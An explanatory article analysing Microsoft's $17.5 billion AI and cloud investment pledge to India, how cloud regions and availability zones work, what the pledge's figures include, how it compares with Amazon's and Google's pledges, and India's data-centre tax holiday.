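# Microsoft's $17.5 billion AI and cloud commitment to India

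## Microsoft's promise to India and the terms needed to read it

On 9 December 2025 Microsoft announced that it would invest $17.5 billion in India over calendar years 2026 to 2029. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted the news on X after meeting Prime Minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi. Microsoft described the sum as its largest investment in Asia, on top of the $3 billion it pledged to India in January 2025. According to the German broadcaster DW's *India* (2025), Nadella was on a three-day visit to meet policymakers and attend AI events in Bengaluru and Mumbai, and Google had promised India $15 billion two months earlier. Microsoft's pledge is part of the nearly $80 billion that large technology companies have promised India, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026).

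Microsoft arranged its promise under three "pillars" of scale, skills and sovereignty. Scale means data centres, with a new site in Hyderabad due to open in mid-2026 and expansions of three older ones. Skills means training, usually called "skilling" in India. Microsoft aims to teach AI skills to 20 million Indians by 2030, double its earlier target. Sovereignty means sovereign cloud services, which give customers more control over where their data is stored, who can access it and which rules apply. Under this pillar, Microsoft also promised to process requests to Copilot, its AI assistant, inside India. The company also promised AI features for two labour ministry portals that serve informal workers, which it listed under "population scale", although they have little to do with building data centres. Microsoft attached no sum of money to any pillar, so the pillars do not show how the spending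 will be divided.

Microsoft has operated in India since 1990 (Microsoft, 2015), and in 1998 it set up a development centre in Hyderabad that is now one of its largest outside the United States. In September 2014, on his first visit as chief executive, Nadella promised cloud services from Indian data centres by the end of 2015 (Microsoft, 2014). The company opened sites in Pune, Chennai and Mumbai on 29 September 2015. Sverdlik (2015) noted in *Microsoft Launches Three Cloud Data Centers in India* that this made Microsoft the first of the top American public cloud providers to serve India from inside the country, while Amazon was still building. Microsoft had about 6,500 employees in India then and more than 22,000 when it made the $17.5 billion commitment.

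### A bank chooses where to run its payments

An Indian bank that needs somewhere to run its payment system, the software that moves money between accounts, could buy servers and keep them in its own building. Or it could rent computing from a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centres around the world and rents them to other organisations. The best-known hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Microsoft's rental service is called Azure. According to Microsoft (2026), the company's network has more than 80 regions in 34 countries, with over 500 data centres.

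The bank must first choose a region, which Microsoft's *What are Azure regions?* defines as one or more data centres on a fast shared network, typically within a large metropolitan area. Every kilometre between the bank's customers and the servers adds a little delay to each payment. Each region also lies inside a "geography", usually a country, which serves as a fixed boundary for stored data, so a bank legally required to keep its records in India must pick an Indian region.

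Many regions consist of several availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. According to Microsoft's *What are availability zones?*, zones are typically several kilometres apart, which keeps most local accidents from affecting more than one. They are also usually within 100 kilometres of each other, and Microsoft aims for a signal to travel between them and back in under about two milliseconds. This short delay allows synchronous replication, in which data is saved in two or more zones before the system confirms it. A payment system, for example, can record each transfer this way before telling the customer that it has gone through, so the record survives if one zone then loses power.

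Two zones already give the bank a spare, but it wants a third in case the connection between them fails. Suppose zones A and B each hold a full copy of the accounts, and the cable between them breaks. The software in each zone cannot detect whether the other has been destroyed or is only unreachable. If both keep running, which engineers call a split brain, a customer with 10,000 rupees can spend the money once through each zone. If both stop, nobody can pay for anything. With a third zone, any two that can still reach each other form a majority and keep running, while the isolated one stops.

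The copies have to sit in three different zones. Microsoft's *Two zones or three*, a guide for engineers, warns that three copies spread over only two zones can fail, because losing the zone with two copies leaves only one, which is not a majority. The guide also treats "three zones everywhere" as a lazy rule. Two zones are enough for the web pages where the bank's customers enter payment orders, because those pages hold no accounts.

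Three zones can even cost less than two. If the bank needs 100 servers running after losing a zone, it needs 100 in each of two zones, for a total of 200, or 50 in each of three, for a total of 150. But renting in a region with three zones does not by itself spread the payment system across them. Microsoft copies some services between zones automatically, while others stay in one zone unless the customer builds a duplicate in another and arranges the switch to it.

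### Why one region is not enough

Zones protect the bank against the loss of one zone but not of a whole region, a risk that became real in March 2026. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, reported for the Associated Press that drones had directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon described two of the three zones in its Emirati region as "significantly impaired" in a status message reproduced in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. A system that needs a majority of its three zones cannot keep running on one.

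Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* reports that ADCB, an Abu Dhabi bank, temporarily lost its mobile app and contact centre, and that phone banking was disrupted at Emirates NBD in Dubai. Chan called the disruption localised and limited compared with earlier software failures that spread worldwide, while TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes massive outages and the failure of standard recovery plans based on multiple zones. Both accounts can be true, since customers elsewhere noticed little, while those who had everything in the Emirates were in serious trouble. Amazon advised customers in the Emirates to restore their systems from backups in other regions, which was possible only for those who had such backups.

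This is the reason for disaster recovery, the practice of keeping a second copy of a system far away, with a plan for switching to it. Microsoft recommends considering several zones and several regions together for mission-critical systems. Pune and Hyderabad are about 500 kilometres apart, so waiting for data centres in both cities to record every transfer would slow each payment down. A bank may therefore let the distant copy run slightly behind. A sudden disaster can then wipe out the last few moments of transactions, so the bank has to decide in advance how much data loss it can accept.

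An Indian bank that must keep its data in the country also needs both its main and disaster-recovery regions to be in India. Atish Bhanushali, head of cloud infrastructure at HDFC Bank, one of the country's largest private banks, told Microsoft that the new Hyderabad region gave the bank a dedicated disaster-recovery site to complement its systems in Pune. Before Hyderabad opened, Pune was the only Indian region with availability zones in Microsoft's *Azure regions list*, so a bank could not have zones in both regions while keeping its data in India.

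Microsoft also links certain regions in pairs, and a few of its services use the pairs to copy data. Hyderabad's partner is Pune, and Pune's partner is Chennai. Microsoft warns that placing a system in a paired region doesn't make it recover automatically, and tells customers to make their own recovery plans.

General availability is the point at which a cloud region or service opens to all customers, with normal support. Before then, cloud companies usually let a small group of customers try a region. More than 125 organisations tested Microsoft's first Indian data centres this way in 2015. The Hyderabad region became generally available on 6 August 2026. A cautious bank would run trials during early access and wait for general availability before trusting the region with real payments. Even then, it should check the list of services, because a generally available region may not run every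 Azure product, and Microsoft said that services in Hyderabad would become available over time.

### What the word "investment" can include

The bank's choice between buying and renting also illustrates the two main kinds of business spending. If it buys its own servers, it makes a capital expenditure, which is money spent on lasting assets such as land, buildings and equipment. If it rents from Microsoft, the rent is an operating expenditure, a running cost like salaries, electricity or maintenance. Microsoft makes a capital expenditure when it buys the servers that the bank rents, and an operating expenditure when it pays the engineers who look after them.

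In a press release, "investment" has no fixed meaning. It can include operating costs as well as the capital expenditure that many readers will assume when a company pledges several billion dollars for data centres. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft promised the United Kingdom $30 billion over the years 2025 to 2028. Half was capital expenditure, and the other half was for "ongoing operations", including a workforce of 6,000 people whom the company already employed.

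In November Microsoft gave a finer breakdown for the United Arab Emirates, where it put its total investment from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion:

| Kind of spending | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in G42, an Emirati AI company | $1.5 billion | none listed |
| Capital expenditure on data centres | over $4.6 billion | over $5.5 billion |
| Local running costs and cost of goods sold | over $1.2 billion | almost $2.4 billion |

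Capital expenditure makes up about two thirds of the Emirati total and half of the British one. Microsoft can fairly include the rest, since wages paid in London or Dubai are real spending there. But a company with thousands of employees in a country would pay most of those wages anyway, so a total that includes them overstates what is new. For India, Microsoft said the $17.5 billion would go to infrastructure, skilling and ongoing operations, but did not say how much would go to each.

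Adding the two kinds of spending together can also count the same thing twice. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life and enter a portion each year as an expense, called depreciation. Adding the server's purchase price to all of a company's yearly expenses therefore counts the server once in full and again in instalments. Microsoft did not explain how it treated depreciation in its Emirati figures.

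### Commitments, contracts and reported spending

A commitment, or pledge, is a company's public statement of what it plans to spend or do by a certain date. The $17.5 billion is a commitment. A contract is legally enforceable, so once Microsoft has signed with a builder or ordered chips from a supplier, it owes them money. Reported spending comes last and is the money Microsoft has already spent and recorded in its accounts, which auditors examine.

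Microsoft's annual report to American regulators, for the financial year that ended on 30 June 2026, covers the second and third of these for the company as a whole. Microsoft listed $34.6 billion due under construction contracts, $194.1 billion in purchase commitments, mostly for data centres, and $443.5 billion in leases. In the filing, "commitment" refers to orders and contracts already in place, a stricter sense than in a press release. The table has no line for India or any other country. The Indian pledge would also be hard to detect in the company's global spending. Spread evenly over four years, $17.5 billion is about $4.4 billion a year, while Microsoft's yearly spending on property and equipment rose by $51.4 billion in the 2026 financial year.

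Microsoft stated its Indian pledge in calendar years (CY), but its financial year (FY) runs from July to June, so FY2026 began in July 2025. The pledge's four years therefore overlap five financial years, covering only half of the first and half of the last, which makes comparisons harder. Indian sources count in crore, or units of 10 million, so Rs 15,000 crore is 150 billion rupees, about $2 billion at the 2022 exchange rate.

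Outsiders can confirm that Microsoft has spent the $17.5 billion only if the company publishes its spending in India. Nadella's 2014 promise to open local cloud services by the end of 2015, which Microsoft met three months early, was easier to check because any customer could find out whether the services had opened.

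## How the total of nearly $80 billion was added up

IANS published its total of nearly $80 billion on 2 July 2026 and described all of it as money for AI and cloud infrastructure. It credited the figure to an analysis by One World Outlook, but did not give the analysis's title or explain its method. IANS listed the three pledges behind the total: $48 billion from Amazon, $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Google. These add up to $80.5 billion, slightly more than the "nearly $80 billion" IANS reported, and Microsoft's pledge makes up 21.7% of that sum.

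Three days earlier, another Indian news agency, ANI, had covered a report by the brokerage ICICI Securities that listed the same three pledges. A summary at the top of ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026) totals them at $80.5 billion and labels the whole sum "AI-focused data centre infrastructure". That label is wrong for about a third of the money, which Amazon intends for its other businesses.

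### Amazon's $48 billion

On 10 December 2025, a day after Microsoft's announcement, Amazon (2025) pledged more than $35 billion "across all its businesses in India" through 2030. On 25 June 2026, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Modi in New Delhi and announced another $13 billion, only for AI and cloud infrastructure. The two pledges total $48 billion for 2026 to 2030.

Amazon runs an online shop, a fast delivery service for everyday goods and a video service in India, as well as Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that competes with Microsoft's Azure. Amazon said the $35 billion would pay for data centres, but also for transport networks, digital payment systems, a larger "talent pool" and fulfilment centres, the warehouses where staff pack and ship orders. It planned to open more than 20 fulfilment centres and over 100 delivery stations in 2026. The IANS total therefore counts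 retail warehouses as AI and cloud infrastructure.

Amazon said it planned to spend "over $21 billion" on AI and cloud infrastructure between 2026 and 2030 and would expand its data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad. Since $13 billion of this was new in June, roughly $8 billion must already have been part of the December pledge. That leaves about $27 billion for the rest of Amazon's business in India.

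IANS confused these figures when it wrote that Amazon's "fresh commitment" included more than $21 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure. The fresh commitment was $13 billion. The larger figure is Amazon's AI and cloud total for all five years, including both earlier and new commitments.

Some of the older $8 billion may have been pledged well before December 2025. In May 2023 AWS promised to invest $12.7 billion in Indian cloud infrastructure by 2030, according to Amazon's *AWS’s long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores* (2023). On 4 December 2025, six days before the $35 billion pledge, Amazon (2025) said it was "on track" to invest that sum. Spread evenly from 2023 to 2030, $12.7 billion is about $1.6 billion a year, or $7.9 billion over the last five years, which is very close to the $8 billion. The match could be a coincidence, because real spending is never so even and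 Amazon did not mention the 2023 pledge in its June announcement. If it is not, a tenth of the $80.5 billion had been pledged three years before IANS reported the total.

Amazon's total probably includes wages too. The company says it had invested nearly $40 billion in India by December 2025. That figure comes from a report by the consultancy Keystone Strategy and includes "compensation to employees". Amazon now puts its investment from 2010 to 2030 at over $88 billion, which is roughly the $40 billion plus the new $48 billion. Adding the two makes sense only if both cover the same kinds of spending, but Amazon did not say explicitly that they do.

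Modi described Amazon's investment more accurately than the news agencies did. In a post reproduced on PMINDIA, the prime minister's office website, he welcomed "Amazon's record $48 billion investment in India" and did not mention AI.

### Google's $15 billion

Google's money is for a single project, an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh. Google (2025) announced the hub on 14 October 2025 and promised approximately $15 billion for it over the five years from 2026 to 2030. The company described the hub as "gigawatt-scale", meaning that the data centres will need around a billion watts of power.

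Google broke ground on the hub on 28 April 2026 and said it would have three data centre campuses (Google, 2026). The total was still $15 billion in October 2026, when *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reported that the first phase would open in 2028.

Google's $15 billion pledge is the closest of the three to a pure infrastructure figure, but it covers more than data centres. It includes a landing point for several undersea cables, which will give India an eastern route in addition to those at Mumbai and Chennai. Google also promised to work with local partners on power lines, clean energy and energy storage. Prokerala's *Global firms double down on India with multi-billion dollar investment commitments* (2026), an IANS story, adds AI training, but it dates the pledge to February 2026, four months after it was made, so it is weak evidence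 for what the $15 billion covers.

On 1 December 2026, Google and the state government announced three additions to the project: a plant in Visakhapatnam for assembling racks of AI hardware, a logistics centre and a three-year energy programme, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). The newspaper gave no new total, and it is unclear whether Google will pay for these out of the $15 billion or on top of it.

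Google's own share of the hub's cost is also unclear. Two Indian partners are leading construction of the buildings. They are AdaniConneX, a data centre venture of the Adani Group, and Nxtra, which belongs to the telecoms company Airtel. The Adani Group planned to put about $5 billion into the project, according to Ekantipur (2025), a Nepali news site that drew on Indian media and on comments by the group's finance chief to Bloomberg. That money could be part of Google's $15 billion or in addition to it.

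The IANS total avoids this problem because it includes Google's figure but not Adani's. A list that added Adani's $5 billion as a separate pledge might count the same buildings twice, once when Adani pays to build them and again when Google pays to use them.

### A total for AI and cloud alone

Counting only the AI and cloud part of Amazon's pledge, $21 billion, gives a fairer comparison. Adding Microsoft's $17.5 billion and Google's $15 billion brings the total to about $53.5 billion, and Microsoft's share is about 33%.

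Even this total includes more than infrastructure. Microsoft's figure includes training and the running costs of its Indian operations, and Google's includes undersea cables and energy projects. Amazon said its $21 billion was for "expanding and supporting" AI and cloud infrastructure, and "supporting" could include salaries and electricity. None of the three companies said how much of its figure was capital expenditure.

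The companies have not published how much of each pledge is capital expenditure and how much is running costs, so Microsoft's share of the total could plausibly be a fifth or a third. If half of its Indian pledge is capital expenditure, as in its British one, Microsoft has promised $8.75 billion for lasting assets. That is about 20% of a $44.75 billion total if the other two pledges count in full. This calculation may understate Microsoft's share, since Amazon's and Google's figures may contain running costs too.

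### Four years against five

The three pledges also cover different periods. Microsoft's runs from 2026 to 2029, and the other two run a year longer, to the end of 2030. Yearly averages take account of this:

| Pledge | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all businesses | $48 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $9.6 billion |
| Amazon, AI and cloud only | over $21 billion | 2026 to 2030 | at least $4.2 billion |
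| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | about $4.4 billion |
| Google | about $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | about $3 billion |

Amazon promised more than twice as much per year across all its businesses as Microsoft did. For AI and cloud alone, Microsoft's yearly rate is slightly higher, but the difference is too small to mean much. Amazon gave only a lower limit, "over $21 billion", and if the actual amount is $21.9 billion, the yearly rates are the same. Microsoft's rate also includes training and staff costs that Amazon's may not.

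Microsoft's share is also larger when measured by yearly spending rather than by total. It is about 26% of the combined yearly rate counting all of Amazon's pledge, and about 38% counting only the AI and cloud part. These shares apply only to 2026 through 2029, because Microsoft has not yet said what it will spend in India in 2030.

The averages make the pledges easier to compare but do not predict what each company will spend in a given year. Google, for example, started building in April 2026 and does not expect to open the first phase until 2028. Companies usually install servers after the buildings are ready, so much of Google's spending could come late in the period. Connecting to the grid may cause further delays. ICICI Securities warned that a 50-megawatt connection takes three to five years in some markets, and a one-gigawatt hub needs 20 times as much power.

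### How the total grew from $67.5 billion

IANS had added up the same three companies' pledges once before, on 10 December 2025, the day Amazon announced its $35 billion. IANS's *Amazon, Microsoft, Google bet big on India* put the total at $67.5 billion, of which Microsoft's share was 25.9%.

Microsoft and Google did not change their figures between December and July. The whole increase of $13 billion came from Amazon, and it pushed Microsoft's share down to 21.7% although Microsoft had withdrawn nothing. The fall is steeper if only Amazon's AI and cloud money counts, because all of the new money went there:

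| What counts from Amazon | Total, December 2025 | Microsoft's share | Total, July 2026 | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | $67.5 billion | 25.9% | $80.5 billion | 21.7% |
| AI and cloud only | about $40.5 billion | about 43% | about $53.5 billion | about 33% |

Other versions of these totals list different companies. *US tech giants bet big on India's AI future* (Lokmat Times, January 2026), another IANS story, credited "at least $67.5 billion" to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, but the first three account for the entire sum without Meta.

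A figure of almost $80 billion had also appeared more than six months before the IANS story, in *Why Big Tech Has Committed Almost $80 Billion To India* (Ahmed, 2025), an opinion piece for the broadcaster NDTV. Ahmed started from the same three pledges and reached "more than $80 billion" by adding "a few other players". He mentioned the chipmaker Intel's partnership with the Indian conglomerate Tata, but did not list the other amounts. Amazon promised another $13 billion between December and July, though the two headlines give nearly the same total. Ahmed also expected some of the pledges to take longer than planned, and some to shrink.

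In February 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, said the country hoped to attract as much as $200 billion for data centres over the next few years. Roy (2026), in *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment*, reported for the Associated Press that this included the Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledges. At the time they came to $67.5 billion, about a third of the total. But that figure again counts all of Amazon's $35 billion, which Roy described as money "to expand its business". If only the AI and cloud part of Amazon's pledge is counted, the three companies had promised about a fifth of the $200 billion.

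Both IANS totals leave out the $3 billion that Microsoft pledged separately in January 2025. Including it would raise the July total to $83.5 billion and Microsoft's share to 24.6%. Microsoft planned to spend the money by the end of 2026. Some of it therefore belongs to 2025, before any of the three larger pledges began, which is a reason to leave it out, but the rest falls in 2026, which all three pledges cover. If Amazon's $48 billion does include what remained of its 2023 promise, IANS counted an older pledge for Amazon but not for Microsoft.

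## The money: $3 billion in January 2025, $17.5 billion in December 2025

On 7 January 2025, Nadella announced that Microsoft would invest $3 billion in India over two years. Jayaraman (2025) reported in *Microsoft's $3 Billion Investment in India to Boost AI Innovation* that the money was for training and for cloud and AI infrastructure, including new data centres. Microsoft had three cloud regions in India at the time and planned to open a fourth in 2026.

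IndBiz's *Microsoft announces US$3 billion AI and cloud investment in India* (2025), an article on an Indian government website, described the investment as Microsoft's largest single expansion in the country. It wrongly reported that the company had not specified a timeline, because the title of Microsoft's announcement included the words "over two years" (Microsoft, 2025). In December 2025 the company said it was on track to spend the $3 billion by the end of 2026, which fits that timeline.

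Microsoft's $17.5 billion pledge is nearly six times as large as its $3 billion pledge, but it covers four years instead of two. If the money is spread evenly, promised spending in India rises from $1.5 billion a year to about $4.4 billion, roughly three times as much.

### The $20.5 billion total

Microsoft now adds the two pledges together. When the Hyderabad region opened in August 2026, Microsoft (2026) quoted Puneet Chandok, its president for India and South Asia, on the company's "$20.5 billion investment commitment to India's cloud and AI future". Rediff's *Microsoft India's AI Strategy, Investment, And Human-Centric Approach* (2026), an interview by the news agency PTI, gave the same total in September.

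The $3 billion covers 2025 and 2026, and the $17.5 billion covers the four years from 2026 to 2029, so the two pledges overlap in 2026. If Microsoft spent each one evenly, it would spend $1.5 billion in 2025, about $5.9 billion in 2026 and about $4.4 billion in each of the next three years. Microsoft said the second pledge comes on top of the first, so it shouldn't count the same dollar towards both, but outsiders cannot tell which pledge a server bought in 2026 belongs to.

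The cost of the Hyderabad region is hard to assign to a single commitment. *Microsoft Says Its Biggest Data Centre in India Will Be Operational*, a Reuters story carried by Republic World, counted the new site as part of the $17.5 billion. But that spending starts in 2026, and Microsoft planned to open the site in the middle of that year. Builders must have done much of the work earlier, so part of the cost presumably belongs to the $3 billion or to a 2022 plan to spend Rs 15,000 crore.

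The two pledges may also count different kinds of spending. NextBillion's *Microsoft Announces US $3 Billion Investment Over Two Years in India* (2025) reproduces the opening of the January 2025 announcement, which lists infrastructure and skilling. The December announcement adds "ongoing operations". If the $17.5 billion includes the wages of existing staff and the $3 billion does not, the $20.5 billion total combines two different measures.

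### What "ongoing operations" adds

Microsoft said its ongoing operations in India include its workforce of more than 22,000 people in Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Pune and other cities. Some run data centres, and others sell to and support Indian customers. Many develop products that Microsoft sells worldwide, such as Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants. This development work doesn't add computing power for Indian customers such as hospitals and banks.

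Microsoft still gave no breakdown of the money when it opened the Hyderabad region in August 2026. On its earnings call in July 2026, Microsoft (2026) gave capital expenditure for the whole company but no figure for India.

Microsoft did not publish a yearly schedule for the spending, so its only deadline is the end of 2029. It could spend little until 2028, catch up in 2029 and still keep its promise.

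### An illustration of what may be left for data centres

The calculation below is an illustration. Its cost figures are assumptions and do not come from Microsoft.

Suppose that Microsoft employs 22,000 people in India throughout the four years. Suppose also that electricity, maintenance, rent and training cost it $500 million a year, or $2 billion in total. If an average employee costs $60,000 a year, including benefits and office space, the payroll is $1.32 billion a year and about $5.3 billion over four years. Subtracting both amounts from $17.5 billion leaves about $10.2 billion for buildings, servers and other equipment. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of an employee:

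| Assumed yearly cost per employee | Payroll, 2026 to 2029 | Other running costs | Left for data centres | Share of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll not counted | $0 | $2 billion | $15.5 billion | 89% |
| $40,000 | $3.5 billion | $2 billion | $12.0 billion | 68% |
| $60,000 | $5.3 billion | $2 billion | $10.2 billion | 58% |
| $80,000 | $7.0 billion | $2 billion | $8.5 billion | 48% |

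Capital expenditure made up half of Microsoft's pledge to Britain and two thirds of its pledge to the United Arab Emirates. The last three rows fall in about the same range, which makes them plausible. But the Indian workforce is much larger than the British one and does different work, so the true share for India could lie outside that range.

Higher wages could also increase payroll, leaving less of a fixed $17.5 billion for data centres. Chandok told Reuters in May 2026 that hiring people to develop AI features was getting harder and described a "war for talent".

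Training probably makes much less difference. Microsoft had trained 5.6 million of its promised 20 million people by December 2025. If training each of the remaining 14.4 million cost $20, the total would be $288 million, less than 2% of the $17.5 billion pledge.

In the quarter that ended in June 2026, about two thirds of Microsoft's worldwide capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, including the GPUs that run AI models. If the same split applied to the $10.2 billion for data centres in the third row, about $6.8 billion would go to short-lived equipment and $3.4 billion to buildings and other long-lived assets.

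### India's place in Microsoft's worldwide spending

Microsoft's capital expenditure exceeded $145 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. The Indian pledge averages about $4.4 billion a year, or about 3% of that.

The latest forecast makes India's share smaller still. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said on 28 October 2026 that capital expenditure would reach about $170 billion in calendar year 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). India's yearly average is about 2.6% of that. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion worldwide in the quarter that ended in September, a rate of $17.5 billion about every five weeks.

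These percentages are probably too high, because the Indian figure includes running costs and the worldwide figures do not. If $10.2 billion went to data centres, as in the illustration, India would receive about $2.6 billion a year, or 1.5% of the worldwide total.

Microsoft's forecast for 2026 has also changed because of lease accounting, which is unrelated to how much it builds. The company leases some of its data centres. It counts finance leases as capital expenditure but not operating leases. A finance lease covers most of a building's useful life, so accountants treat it as similar to a purchase.

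In July 2026 Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease, which used to cover a building's entire assumed life, now covers three fifths of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases. The change lowered the company's spending forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion without changing actual spending (Fortune, 2026).

The later fall to $170 billion was separate from that accounting change. Microsoft had expected to spend more than $50 billion in the September quarter but spent about $5 billion less, which Hood attributed to other companies delivering capacity late.

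The new rule makes it harder to compare Microsoft's spending in India with its spending elsewhere. Rent on an Indian data centre under an operating lease could count towards the $17.5 billion as a running cost but would not appear in Microsoft's worldwide capital expenditure.

The pledge is small for Microsoft but large by Indian standards. The Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), an Indian government explainer, put the country's cloud data centre capacity at around 1,280 megawatts. Microsoft said it added 1,000 megawatts to its worldwide network in the June quarter.

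### Signs that Microsoft is spending the money

The clearest official statement about actual spending is still from December 2025, that the $3 billion was on track. In August 2026 Microsoft mentioned both pledges again but didn't say how much of either it had spent. The deadline for the $3 billion is 31 December 2026, so Microsoft was not yet late at the start of December.

There are physical signs of spending. The Hyderabad cloud region is open, and Microsoft has signed long-term agreements in India tied to more than 1,000 megawatts of new solar, wind and hybrid energy projects. Over 630 megawatts of that capacity was operating by August.

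The energy agreements are contracts, so they are stronger evidence than a pledge, but they show little about the $17.5 billion. In a power purchase agreement, a developer usually pays to build the solar or wind farm, and the customer promises to buy its electricity for many years. Microsoft's payments would then be running costs spread over that period. The company also did not say when it signed each agreement, so some may be older than both pledges.

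If payroll counts towards the pledge, Microsoft has already spent some of the $17.5 billion, because it has paid its Indian staff throughout 2026. At the illustration's figure of $60,000 per employee, wages alone would account for $1.3 billion in the first year.

Indian company accounts and land records could show part of the spending. Land records could show the price of a site, but not the cost of the servers that Microsoft will later install there, which can be far higher. An Indian subsidiary's accounts may include wages, buildings and equipment, but would exclude anything owned by another company in the group. Indian companies generally report on years from April to March, so the accounts covering the end of 2026 will run to March 2027. Even complete accounts would not show which spending Microsoft assigns to which pledge.

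### Demand from Indian customers

Microsoft has commercial reasons to build in India. Chandok told Reuters in May 2026 that there was "massive demand" there for Azure and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work, which costs $30 a month per user.

Microsoft has reported only that Azure's sales in India showed "strong double-digit growth" over the last two years, which could mean anything from 10% to 99%. Azure's worldwide revenue grew by 48% in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, so it is unclear whether Azure is growing faster or slower in India than elsewhere.

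In May 2026, the IT services companies Infosys, Cognizant and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) had about 50,000 Copilot licences each. In July, Nadella said that Infosys, TCS and Wipro had each bought 60,000 or more. By August, Infosys, TCS, Wipro and LTM had together signed up for more than 400,000.

At the list price, 400,000 licences would bring in $144 million a year, about 3% of the $4.4 billion a year that Microsoft has promised to spend. Large customers often negotiate discounts, so the real amount may be lower. Microsoft also said that more than 90% of the companies in the NIFTY 100, an index of large Indian firms, use Copilot, but a company with only ten licences would count towards that figure.

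The larger opportunity is India's public cloud market as a whole, where the research firm IDC expects spending to grow by 22.2% a year and reach $45.7 billion by 2030. It expects AI spending to grow twice as fast. These figures come from a comment by IDC's research director that Microsoft included in its own Hyderabad announcement.

Working backwards at the same growth rate gives a market of about $20.5 billion in 2026, which matches Microsoft's combined pledge only by coincidence. From 2026 to 2029, Indian customers would spend about $113 billion with all cloud providers. Microsoft would need about 15% of that to bring in as much as it has promised to spend. This is a rough test, since data centres built in 2029 will earn money for years afterwards and some of Microsoft's spending pays for products sold abroad. But it suggests that the pledge could make sense on Indian demand alone if the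 forecast is right.

Hood said in October that demand for computing power still exceeded supply worldwide. Microsoft could also use data centers in India to serve some of the customers waiting in other countries, and in 2026 the Indian government created a tax exemption to encourage this.

### The tax holiday to 2047

On 1 February 2026 the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed a tax holiday for foreign companies that serve customers around the world from Indian data centres. The exemption runs from the tax year that began in April 2026 to the one that ends on 31 March 2047. Outlook Business' *AI Booster* quotes her as saying she wanted to "boost investment in data centres".

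Suppose a Microsoft company outside India rents computing power from a Microsoft company in India, whose data centre costs $100 million a year to run. The foreign company uses that computing power to sell cloud services to a shop in Singapore. India does not tax the foreign company's profit on that sale, but it does tax the Indian company's profit.

Because the two companies belong to the same group, they could agree on a very low rent that leaves almost no profit in India. Tax authorities normally guard against this by asking what unrelated companies would have charged. India offers a simpler option, called a safe harbour, under which the authorities accept the price without a detailed check if the Indian company charges its costs plus 15%. In this example, it charges $115 million and reports a profit of $15 million. At an assumed tax rate of 25%, India collects $3.75 million.

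The exemption does not apply to services for users in India, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*. The foreign company must sell to those users through an Indian reseller, which pays tax on its profit like any other local business. A data centre that served only Indian banks would therefore gain little from the exemption.

The original law set several other conditions, and a company had to meet all of them, according to International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus*. The government had to approve the foreign company by name and also approve the data centre. An Indian company had to own and operate the data centre, and the foreign company could not own or operate any of its physical infrastructure. In the example, the Indian company would have to own the servers as well as the building.

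In August 2026 parliament loosened these rules. PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* explains that the bill removed both approvals and let Indian companies lease a data centre instead of owning it. The bill became law that month with the president's assent, according to The New Indian Express' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent* (2026). Foreign companies must still use Indian resellers and supply information to the authorities. The government can also set further conditions for data centres, according to TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, a copy of the official explanation.

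Microsoft could probably qualify if it organised its Indian business in this way, since the safe harbour is for data centres that belong to the same group as their foreign customer. Its August announcement about Hyderabad does not mention the exemption.

### Whether the tax holiday brings new investment

Supporters argue that companies need predictable taxes before they will spend billions on buildings that take years to pay for themselves. Other countries are competing for the same projects. The Press Information Bureau cites a United Nations estimate that data centres made up more than a fifth of the value of new-site investment projects worldwide in 2025.

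Tax advisers at large consulting firms described a narrower purpose, telling Business Today (2026) that the exemption was meant to avoid future disputes over foreign cloud companies that store software or data in Indian data centres. Without a clear rule, a company that used servers in Hyderabad to serve customers in Singapore might worry that India would later claim tax on those sales, and could avoid the risk by putting the servers in another country.

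The exemption's cost to India depends on whether that worry was justified. If Indian courts would never have allowed the tax, the government has given up almost no revenue and has removed a reason for companies to build elsewhere. Otherwise, India is giving up revenue for 21 years, including revenue from data centres that companies had already decided to build.

The dates support the critics' argument that the exemption rewards existing plans. Microsoft announced its $17.5 billion almost eight weeks before the budget speech, and Google's $15 billion and Amazon's $35 billion were also public by then. Two weeks after the speech, the Press Information Bureau counted nearly $70 billion of data centre investment under way in India and another $90 billion in announced projects. The exemption can't have caused these decisions unless the companies expected it. Amazon's extra $13 billion came in June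 2026, after the exemption became law. That fits the supporters' argument better, although the timing alone does not prove that tax was the reason.

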